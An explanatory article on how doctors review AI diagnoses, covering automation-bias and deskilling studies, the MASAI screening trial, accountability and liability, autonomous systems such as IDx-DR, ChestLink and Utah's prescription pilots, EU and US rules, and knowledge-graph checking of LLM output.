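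An AI system can also mislead a reader by failing to flag an abnormality. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 mammography examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, Sánchez reports that the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. In the arithmetic above, that would be like c falling from about 70% to about 40%, so with f at 3%, review would cut the weaker system's 100 errors to 87 instead of 57. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors in the test set.

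Training doctors about AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. NEJM Clinician summarizes a randomized trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received its suggestions unaltered. For the other group, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, and the group that got the altered suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat.

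### Explanations that persuade

The chest imaging study that AuntMinnie describes tested whether doctors catch more errors when the AI explains its reasons, using 10 readers and 100 cases. Better explanations made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions, but also more likely to accept wrong ones (odds ratio 1.71). Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54).

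The odds of accepting a suggestion are the chance of accepting it divided by the chance of rejecting it, and an odds ratio multiplies those odds. If a reader would otherwise accept 40% of wrong suggestions, an odds ratio of 1.71 raises that to 53%, and one of 0.54 lowers it to about 26%.

In one case, a 50-year-old woman had a lump in her chest wall. The model suggested synovial sarcoma, a soft-tissue cancer, and gave a convincing account of how the CT scan supported this. Four of five readers accepted the suggestion, but she had a different tumour, one that grows from the lining of the lung. In another case, the model correctly suggested mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection, in a man with diabetes. Three of five readers were wrong at first, but all five were right after reading the model's answer.

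Both explanations were detailed and fluent, so a reader could tell the good one from the bad one only by knowing what each disease looks like on a scan. This is presumably why expertise protected people. It supports the claim that the person checking the AI needs to be an expert, and it limits how much money hospitals could save by giving the job to junior staff.

AuntMinnie also reports that descriptions written by radiologists raised the AI's accuracy from 27% to 76%. But the researchers gave the descriptions to GPT-5 and the original images to GPT-4o, an older model, so some of the improvement must come from the change of model.

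### Good advice that doctors don't use

Doctors who are wary of bad AI advice may also reject good advice. In a 2024 randomized trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases using either the usual reference sources alone or those sources plus GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. The researchers suggested that doctors had written poor prompts, stuck to their initial ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but Sánchez notes that the trial didn't test any of these explanations.

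A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies similarly found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone, according to another article in Medical Economics. The article attributes this partly to algorithm aversion, people's tendency to overrule an algorithm even after being told it is more accurate than they are. The effect is strongest in highly trained experts, so the people best able to catch the AI's errors may also often overrule it when it is right.

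Doctors sometimes make good use of AI advice. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, radiologists diagnosed 500 cases from the written findings of brain MRI scans, with and without the LLM DeepSeek-R1. With its help they changed 128 diagnoses, 104 for the better and 24 for the worse, which raised their accuracy from 77% to 93%.

An inaccurate AI can at best save time. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports on ALLIANCE, a randomized trial of Prof. Valmed, an LLM-based product certified for medical use in the European Union. In the trial, 82 doctors in Germany and Norway, only about a quarter of them rheumatologists, each diagnosed three cases of rare disease with the software or with their usual resources.

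| | With Prof. Valmed | Usual resources | Prof. Valmed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top diagnosis correct | 33.3% | 35.0% | 33.3% |
| Correct diagnosis in top three | 49.2% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds | – |

Neither difference in accuracy between the two groups of doctors was statistically significant. The doctors who used the software ended up exactly as accurate as the software. That would be expected if they had mostly adopted its answers, and an exploratory analysis found substantial over-reliance. The software did help them, since they had been right 22% of the time before consulting it. But the doctors who used their usual resources improved just as much, from 23.3% to 35.0%, according to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026).

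The software also made the doctors more confident than the improvement justified. Their average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, while their accuracy rose from 22% to 33%. The trial used only three cases, all rare diseases, so it is weak evidence about the product's general accuracy. A system that got most of the cases right might have produced a very different result.

### Reading first and settling disagreements

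Goh's trial left open whether doctors would benefit from an accurate model if they had a better way of working with it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested this with 70 doctors, using the same cases and scoring as Goh's trial. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse the case, compare its answer with the doctor's, list where the two agreed and disagreed, and comment on each diagnosis. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis before answering, while the others answered first and could then revise.

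| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors who used the AI clearly did better than doctors working alone, whether they saw its analysis before or after giving their own answers. The overall difference between the two orders could be chance, but doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. When doctors who answered first revised their answers, their scores on those parts rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. Their second look at the case may have helped a little even without AI.

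Neither order beat the AI alone. The model was about as capable as the one in Goh's trial, so the structured comparison probably explains much of the improvement over that result, although the doctors in the later trial also had more experience with AI. But the researchers didn't plant any errors. When the AI is usually right, an arrangement that makes doctors follow it will score well, so the trial can't show which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

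The AI's second opinion also wasn't independent. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the model tended to repeat them despite instructions to ignore them. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. Software could easily avoid this by sending the model the case without the doctor's answers.

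Some evidence suggests that committing to an answer first limits the harm from wrong advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-rays gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's feedback and could then change their minds. Across the whole group, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong, so the feedback would raise overall accuracy unless the AI was wrong in about three quarters of cases or more. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong. The whole group's fall is much smaller than the one in the mammogram experiment, but the tasks were different, so answering first may not be the reason.

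Doraiswamy and Benioff (2025), in *AI Is Revolutionizing Health Care. But It Can't Replace Your Doctor*, also recommend that doctors read a scan before seeing the AI's result. One of them was part of a Duke University team that tested an FDA-cleared tool for finding swelling and tiny bleeds on brain MRI scans. The tool helped expert radiologists find more of these problems but often flagged harmless blurs as dangerous. Reading the scan first is sensible when a tool raises many false alarms, but the essay doesn't report a test of whether it works better than seeing the AI's result first.

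Settling disagreements can still reduce errors when the AI is very accurate, if the doctor's answer really is independent. Suppose the AI and a doctor each judge whether 1,000 scans show a tumour. The AI is wrong on 30, the doctor is wrong on 100, and their mistakes are unrelated. They are both wrong on 3 scans, which nobody looks at again because their answers agree. They disagree on 124. If another doctor settles 90% of these correctly, about 12 more errors remain, for a total of 15, half as many as the AI made alone. In the first example, the reviewer raised the total from 30 to 38.

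The doctor who settles the disagreements has to be right about more than 78% of them, or the hospital would do better to accept the AI's answer every time. That may be difficult, because hard scans probably cause more disagreements than easy ones. Shared mistakes also reduce the benefit. If the first doctor makes the same mistake on 12 of the AI's 30 errors, total errors rise from 15 to about 23. This arrangement saves no work, since one doctor reads every scan and another reads the 124 disputed ones.

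### MASAI: fewer readings and more cancers found

The best evidence from real patients comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or screening with AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The software also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists.

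Radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results, which cover interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next round, so they include ones that the readers missed.

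| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University presents this as 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93. That difference could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. The improvement in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it comes mainly from the extra cancers found at screening. Per 1,000 women, the AI group had 1.4 more cancers found at screening and only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might have surfaced later, and some might never have caused harm. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, so it can't show how much finding the extra cancers helped.

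Even so, this is a success. The trial ruled out a large increase in interval cancers, which should have become more common if radiologists had stopped looking carefully wherever the AI marked nothing, as the eye-tracking study suggests they might.

MASAI shows that a hospital can vary the amount of human checking from case to case without losing accuracy. This arrangement has the strongest results of those tested on patients. The trial doesn't show how many AI errors the radiologists caught, because no group had the AI reading alone. For written cases, a structured comparison of the doctor's answer and the AI's did better than giving doctors a chatbot, and having doctors approve AI drafts seems to be the weakest form of review. No trial has compared all of these arrangements on the same cases.

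Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when its output is easy to check. A radiologist can look at a marked spot on a mammogram in seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis may require redoing most of the reasoning. This would explain why MASAI succeeded and Goh's trial didn't, although neither trial tested this explanation.

### Loss of skill

The value of c could also fall over time if doctors get worse at working without AI. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen during the procedure. Sánchez reports that in one randomized trial of 685 patients, this raised the share with at least one detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

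Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after the centres started using AI. In the three months before, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without AI. The drop of 6 percentage points has a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

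The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. The patients may have differed in the later months, or the doctors may have been busier. The Hospitalist reports that once the centres had introduced the AI, they assigned colonoscopies at random to be done with or without it. This makes it less likely that the unaided group had fewer adenomas to find because doctors had saved the AI for patients who seemed likely to have them. Three months is too short to show whether a loss of skill lasts.

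*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian study, found no lasting loss of skill. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
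|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from before to after in either group. For experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 falls outside that range, so the Norwegian study is evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish one. However, the two studies counted different things, and some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase.

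Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they did the unaided colonoscopies, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may regain any skill they lose once they stop using AI. This would be reassuring if a hospital's software failed for a month, but less so for routine review, where doctors use AI every day.

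Neither study covers doctors who learn the job with AI from the start and may never learn to do it without AI. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that deskilling has no established solution yet. Sánchez proposes that hospitals regularly test how well doctors do without AI. A hospital that measures only their results with AI could miss a decline in their own ability, because the software would make up for it in every case except the ones it gets wrong.

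## Responsibility, law and systems that work without a doctor

One reason to have a doctor check an AI diagnosis is to catch errors. Another is that someone has to answer for the decision, which means explaining it to the patient and facing a court or licensing board if it was careless. A person can do either job without doing the other. A doctor who signs 200 AI reports a day without reading them is answerable for all of them but catches no errors. An auditor who reviews a sample of last month's reports may find plenty of errors but has no responsibility to any one patient.

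As AI gets more accurate, a reviewer has fewer errors to catch and may start to introduce more than she corrects. The need for someone to be accountable for errors doesn't shrink in the same way, because a patient harmed by a system that is wrong once in 10,000 cases still deserves an explanation.

### The argument from accountability

In October 2026 two physicians, Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School, made this case in Annals of Internal Medicine. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports that they accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosing from written cases and health records. They are concerned about the decisions that follow a diagnosis. Guidelines reflect the patients researchers studied, and many real patients have other illnesses, difficult circumstances or different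 goals. A good doctor will therefore often depart from the guideline, and Parsons and Rodman think a person has to answer for that choice.

Suppose the smoker's pneumonia is bad enough that a guideline recommends hospital admission, but he looks after his wife, who has dementia, and won't leave her. His doctor might prescribe tablets and phone him every day. If he gets worse at home, the doctor has to be able to explain why she agreed to the risk.

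Parsons and Rodman describe the clinician's lasting role as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision that follows". They argue that this ownership is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the outcome. They also think that having a stake changes the decision, because a doctor who expects to see the patient again will consider which choices would preserve the patient's trust if things went badly.

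Having something to lose can also make decisions worse. Doctors who fear lawsuits sometimes order tests that do more to protect the doctor than to help the patient.

The argument also supports much less than a check on every AI output. It is about choosing treatment, so someone could accept all of it and still let software decide alone whether an X-ray shows pneumonia. Even some treatment decisions involve little weighing of goals, such as renewing a blood pressure drug that has worked for years. A doctor who approves AI drafts without thinking about them doesn't meet Parsons and Rodman's condition, since she isn't reasoning about the decision.

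Other writers want doctors less involved. In an article summarized by Advisory Board (2026), they argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at taking a history, ordering tests and managing chronic disease. They oppose having physicians work alongside AI tools.

### Could a company answer for the decision?

A company or hospital could take over some of what an accountable doctor does. It can usually pay more compensation than an individual, and one software update can fix the cause of an error for every later patient. Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company behind IDx-DR, has said it accepts liability for its device's performance and carries malpractice insurance.

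Putting all the responsibility on doctors can also be unfair. In a Medical Economics article, Christopher Myers of the Carey Business School says that expecting physicians to understand and apply AI perfectly on their own is like expecting pilots to design their aircraft in flight. He and his co-authors want health care organizations to carry more of the burden, for example by providing training and feedback.

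Liability gives a company a reason to be careful only if patients find out about its errors. Suppose its software makes 100 harmful mistakes in a year, and each would lead to $500,000 in compensation if the patient claimed. The company would save money by spending up to $50 million to prevent the mistakes if all 100 patients claimed, but only up to $2.5 million if five did. A patient whose scan was wrongly reported as normal may not find out for years, so liability works much better if someone independent also audits the company's results.

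The smoker's doctor agreed on a risk with him and kept in touch while he took it, which a company would find harder to do. Parsons and Rodman's argument is therefore strongest when the right treatment depends on the patient's priorities, and weakest when a result leads to the same next step for nearly everyone. The systems that already work without a doctor mostly deal with the second kind of case.

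### Eye screening

Diabetes can cause blindness by damaging the small blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, checks photographs of the retina for this damage. In April 2018, it became the first device the FDA authorized to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image.

The terms were narrow, requiring staff at an ordinary clinic to photograph both eyes with one specified model of camera. The software's result is then either a referral to an eye specialist or a repeat screening in 12 months. It gives no result if the photographs are too poor. The FDA also said that people with persistent vision loss or earlier laser treatment of the eye, among others, should not be screened with it.

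The trial behind the decision involved 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The device had a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 people had the disease, it would miss about 13 of them and send about 95 people without the disease to a specialist.

Those errors are less serious here than they would be in a system that decided on surgery. An unnecessary referral means an extra eye examination, and a patient whom the device misses should have another screening a year later, usually before the disease has advanced far. Many people with diabetes also skip their eye examinations, so without the software they would often not be screened at all.

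### Normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports chest X-rays that it classifies as normal and leaves the rest to a radiologist. In 2022 it received the CE mark, which devices need for sale in the European Union, in class IIb, the second-highest of four risk classes. In Oxipit's rollout, a hospital first runs the software on old X-rays, then has radiologists check its new reports, and finally lets it report alone.

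Plesner and colleagues tested ChestLink in a 2023 study of X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. Specialist chest radiologists decided which X-rays were abnormal. ChestLink flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, or 99.1%, while about 72% had been noted as abnormal in the hospitals' original reports. But ChestLink classified only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays as normal and would have left the other 309 to radiologists.

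The software would have reported 130 X-rays alone, about 9% of the total, and 10 of those were abnormal. The 99.1% and the 10 errors in 130 describe the same performance, but the second figure is the one that matters to a patient whose X-ray no radiologist will read. Only one of the 10 was critically abnormal, so most of the errors were probably minor. The study used past X-rays, so it can't show how patients fare where the software reports alone.

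### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah has gone further by letting AI make treatment decisions. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for a company during a supervised trial. To do so, the office needs the agreement of the agency that regulates the industry, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Doctronic's software renews existing prescriptions. The terms are in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title. The patient proves their identity and photographs their pill bottle, and the software compares the label with pharmacy records. It then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent blood tests. If it finds no problems, it can renew the drug for 30,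 60 or 90 days. It can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and it must pass conflicting or complicated cases to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

A doctor approves every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal afterwards. Doctors then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

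Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, considers these meaningful safeguards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. But in April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the program. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That answered the worry about patients at the time, but the board was concerned about renewals without such review, which the program's later stages allow.

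Nolla Health's software, which started in October 2026, writes initial prescriptions for acne. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. The stages in the table come from the company's announcement, as reported in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

| Stage | Patients | Review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 100 | Two doctors approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
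| Two | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| Three | Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation |

Stage one lasts at least four weeks and stage two at least eight. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs written approval from the state, at least 95% agreement with doctors and no serious adverse events. These targets are weaker than they sound. If no serious event occurs in 100 patients, the true rate could still be about 3%, and with 500 patients it could be 0.6%. Nolla describes acne treatment as low risk, so the absence of serious events would be little evidence that the software recognizes acne correctly. The agreement figure may also be too high, because the doctors in stage one approve prescriptions that the software has written, and doctors who approve drafts miss many errors. A fairer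 test would have them write their own prescriptions before seeing the software's.

Doctors who check only a sample of prescriptions can notice over several months that the software is getting worse, but they can't protect most of the patients who get a wrong prescription. If five of a month's prescriptions are wrong and doctors check a random 10%, there is about a 41% chance that they see at least one of the five.

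The agreements also move responsibility from doctors towards companies, so Utah is in effect testing whether a company can answer for prescriptions in place of a doctor. Doctronic's renewals carry a doctor's name, but Utah has promised not to discipline doctors who are only the named prescriber and have no direct contact with the patient. By Parsons and Rodman's standard, these doctors don't own the decision. Patients can still sue Doctronic. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers Nolla, bars the company from using its terms of service to limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the software's outputs.

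### How much these systems need to know about the body

| | What it decides alone | What it leaves to a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| LumineticsCore | Whether someone with diabetes needs an eye specialist | Examination and treatment, and people with eye symptoms |
| ChestLink | That an X-ray is normal | Every other X-ray |
| Doctronic | Whether to renew a drug | New drugs, changed doses and complicated cases |
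| Nolla | Which acne treatment to prescribe | Cases that the software escalates |

None of these tasks requires a general model of the body. LumineticsCore can do its job without representing the heart or the kidneys. Doctronic's software needs a lot of information about 192 drugs and their interactions, but a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the treatment.

ChestLink's task is broader than it looks, because an X-ray is normal only if it shows no disease of any kind. The software leaves most X-rays to radiologists, including nearly three quarters of the normal ones, which makes the task manageable. In the other systems, developers and regulators did this mainly by restricting which patients the software deals with and what it may do.

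An AI system that lacks a model of the body can still work without a doctor checking each case, provided that people who understand the body have set suitable limits. The American College of Physicians takes a similar position in an August 2026 paper approved by its Board of Regents (Psychiatric Times, 2026). According to epocrates, the college thinks autonomous AI should be rare and limited to simple, low-risk decisions, and should always allow a clinician to be brought in.

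Because of limits like these, a system can miss conditions that a broader understanding of medicine would catch. A negative result from LumineticsCore doesn't rule out glaucoma, because the software doesn't test for it. Acne in a woman with irregular periods can be a sign of polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal disorder, and a system could prescribe a suitable acne treatment without anyone checking her hormones. The doctors reviewing the prescription might also miss the disorder if the questionnaire didn't ask about her periods.

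The renewal program has a similar weakness. A pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, but the software can't (comment in Drug Topics, 2026). Lisinopril can also raise potassium in the blood, as can spironolactone, another drug on Doctronic's list. Too much potassium can stop the heart, often with little warning. A system with this medical knowledge can identify the need for a recent blood test, but unless the program receives the result, it can only ask whether the patient has had one.

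### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, most AI medical devices count as high-risk because an outside body must assess them before sale. Some low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves may fall outside this category.

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the official text as of July 2026, developers must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the people overseeing it, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

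- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 doesn't require a doctor to approve each result. Oversight must be in proportion to the system's risks, its level of autonomy and how people use it. The article requires separate confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition from a distance, with some exceptions. A system like ChestLink could therefore comply if the hospital could monitor it, overrule it and switch it off.

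The duty on automation bias is weak given the evidence. Faulty suggestions mislead even doctors trained in AI, so awareness of the problem probably doesn't prevent it. The article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a hospital could meet its wording with a check that catches very few.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as triaging emergency patients, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Those products include medical devices, according to the law firm CMS. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A hospital could therefore keep using an older, unchanged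 diagnostic tool outside the new rules for years.

The requirements may also change before they take effect. Taylor Wessing describes a December 2025 proposal that would make the EU's medical device rules the main framework for devices and limit how far the AI Act applies to them. The device rules already apply, including to ChestLink.

### What US law requires

Under a 2016 US law, whether the FDA regulates AI diagnostic software depends partly on whether a doctor can check the software's diagnosis, but US law has no general rule that a doctor must check it.

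Decision-support software doesn't count as a medical device under this law if it meets certain conditions. It must give recommendations to health professionals, not patients, and use medical information such as symptoms and test results without analysing images or signals. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software. To do this, she would need to see which facts about the patient it used and what evidence supports its advice. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA said it would also not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions.

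The exemption could cover a program that suggests diagnoses to the smoker's doctor from her notes, but not one that reads his X-ray. The requirement to show the basis for a suggestion is hard to meet in substance with an LLM, because the reasons it gives may not match how it produced the answer. The doctor can still check those reasons against the patient's record and the medical literature. But the exemption depends on whether she is able to review the advice, and many doctors who can do so still accept wrong suggestions.

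Autonomous diagnosis is legal if the FDA authorizes a device for it. The 2018 decision on IDx-DR created a category for software that screens retinal images. Manufacturers in this category must provide a training program for the people who take the photographs and clinical evidence of accuracy, including how results vary between users and cameras. These requirements replace a doctor's check of each result with evidence collected in advance, for one disease and a specified way of taking the photographs. Two competing products, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, have since entered the US market through the 510(k) route.

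Utah can suspend only its own rules. Nolla's agreement leaves the company subject to federal law and responsible for any federal permits it needs. Software that analyses a face scan to choose a treatment would probably count as a medical device, so the future of prescribing without a doctor may depend on the FDA as well as the state.

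## Knowledge graphs and retrieval

The systems that already work without a doctor stay within limits set by people who understand the body. A more ambitious approach is to store medical knowledge in a form that software can look up and check its answers against. If this worked well enough, the software could do part of the expert's job.

### What a medical knowledge graph holds

A knowledge graph consists of concepts, called nodes, and the labelled relations that link them. Typical entries are "renal artery – supplies – kidney" and "pneumonia – causes – fever".

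An LLM has usually learned the same facts, but training spreads them across billions of numbers called weights. Nobody can look through the weights and find the fact about the renal artery, and changing them to correct one fact can disturb others. In a graph, someone can read a single entry, see where it came from and delete it if it is wrong. A search of the graph also returns nothing when no entry matches, whereas an LLM often answers anyway. The LLM's advantage is that it can handle ordinary language and questions that nobody planned for.

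Several large collections of medical concepts already exist. The Foundational Model of Anatomy, from the University of Washington, lists tens of thousands of structures in an idealized, typical body and how they are related, such as which is part of which. Hospitals code patient records with SNOMED CT, a vocabulary of more than 350,000 diseases, findings, procedures and other concepts. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), maintained by the US National Library of Medicine, gives all the names for a concept a single code, so that software can treat "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as the same thing. Many LLM experiments use PrimeKG, a public graph that links diseases with symptoms, drugs and genes.

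### What the early programs represented

The idea of giving a program explicit medical knowledge is more than 50 years old. In the early 1970s, Jack Myers, a specialist in internal medicine, and Harry Pople, a computer scientist, began building a diagnostic program at the University of Pittsburgh. Myers recounts in *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR* that Pople's first version included a lot of anatomy and physiology. The program was very slow and often got stuck in loops, so they removed most of that material. Myers thought doctors consciously use such knowledge in only a minority of cases.

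The simplified program, INTERNIST-1, linked diseases to more than 4,100 findings. Each link had one number for how strongly the finding suggests the disease and another for how often the disease produces the finding. Each finding also had a number for how important it is to explain, which was 5 for a massively enlarged spleen and 1 for a poor appetite. The program combined these numbers into a score for each disease and selected a disease when its score was far enough above that of the closest competing disease.

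In 1987 William Schwartz, Ramesh Patil and Peter Szolovits reviewed the field in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine. They found that programs of this kind performed impressively on many cases but couldn't cope when a disease changed over time, or when another disease or earlier treatment altered how it appeared. Such programs would have struggled with the smoker whose steroids hid his fever.

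CASNET, a program developed at Rutgers University in the 1970s, covered only glaucoma, a group of eye diseases. It represented disease as a chain of states. Fluid drains poorly from the eye, so pressure rises, which damages the optic nerve and causes loss of vision. Test results were evidence for particular states, and the path through the states indicated the type of glaucoma and how far it had advanced.

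ABEL, which Patil developed at MIT around 1981, dealt with acid–base disorders and represented physiology at several levels of detail. The top level might record that diarrhoea causes acidosis, and a lower level that diarrhoea removes fluid containing bicarbonate and that losing bicarbonate makes the blood more acidic. ABEL also tracked quantities, so it could detect that a patient's diarrhoea was too mild to account for all of the acidosis and look for a second cause. Schwartz and colleagues give the similar example of a patient whose reported blood loss is too small to explain his anaemia. A program that reasons this way would look for other bleeding or consider a laboratory error.

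The computers of the time were too slow to work through every case in this much detail. Patil's solution was to start with simple associations and go deeper only when they failed to explain the findings, much as doctors are supposed to do.

None of these programs became part of routine care. INTERNIST-1 made doctors retype patient data using exact phrases such as "ABDOMEN PAIN RIGHT UPPER QUADRANT". Somebody also had to add every new disease and finding by hand. If a patient had a finding that was missing from a disease's entry, the program counted it as evidence against that disease, even when the disease was the correct diagnosis. *Meeting the Moment* adds that hospitals had little incentive to adopt such programs. LLMs have largely solved the problem of exact phrases because they can read ordinary notes, but someone still has to keep the knowledge complete and up to date.

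### How a current system uses a graph

Suppose the smoker's notes read "3/52 cough, pyrexial, creps R base", shorthand for three weeks of cough, a fever and crackling at the bottom of the right lung. A system that uses all the common steps would process them roughly as follows.

1. An LLM extracts the medical concepts: cough, fever and crackling in the right lung.
2. The system matches each concept to a node. "Creps", "crackles" and "rales" should all lead to the same one.
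3. It follows the links from those nodes and fetches the connected facts, such as that pneumonia and heart failure can both cause crackles.
4. It ranks these facts. Fever has links to a huge number of diseases, so the system might favour diseases that are also linked to cough and crackles.
5. An LLM receives the notes and the top-ranked facts, and generates an answer.
6. The system splits the answer into separate claims and compares each one with the graph.

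The matching step can easily fail. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, had an LLM write its own searches of PrimeKG. At first the LLM made up node names, and none of its searches returned anything. After the researchers added example searches and a tool that finds the nodes closest in meaning to a phrase, 82% of the searches returned results. They also had to limit how many links the system followed, because some nodes had so many that fetching them all produced millions of rows.

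Matching a term to the wrong concept can be worse than finding no match. "MS" in a patient's notes can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. If the system picks the wrong one, the facts it retrieves may all be true but describe a disease the patient doesn't have.

### Checking "basilar ganglia" and a horseshoe kidney

Google's Med-Gemini report described an infarct in the "basilar ganglia". A strict checker would find no structure with that name in an anatomy graph and flag the phrase. A person could then work out whether it should have referred to the basal ganglia or the basilar artery. This check takes little effort and would have caught an error that was missed in both writing and review.

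Whether a real system would flag the phrase depends on its design. A tool that finds the closest node would probably match "basilar ganglia" to "basal ganglia" and not flag it. KGARevion (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses UMLS codes to match names, and rejects a claim only if both of its concepts are in the graph and the checker classifies the relation as false. If either concept is missing, it treats the graph as incomplete and keeps the claim, so a claim about the "basilar ganglia" would pass.

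This leniency reduces false alarms. Suppose a graph lacks 5% of the terms that radiologists use, and a correct report contains 20 terms. If the gaps are independent, a strict checker has a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). Doctors who get a false alarm on most reports will probably start to ignore the alarms.

Even a perfect strict checker would catch only the wrong word. If the report had described an old infarct in the left basal ganglia of a patient with a normal scan, the checker would have missed the error, because the graph would contain every term and the fact that strokes occur there.

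Horseshoe kidney shows the same limit. SNOMED CT includes the condition, and a graph can record that people who have it are more prone to kidney stones, but neither shows whether a particular patient has it. If a VLM misread a scan of a horseshoe kidney as two normal kidneys, its report would match the graph's description of typical anatomy. The system could find the error only by examining the scan, which is the step the VLM got wrong.

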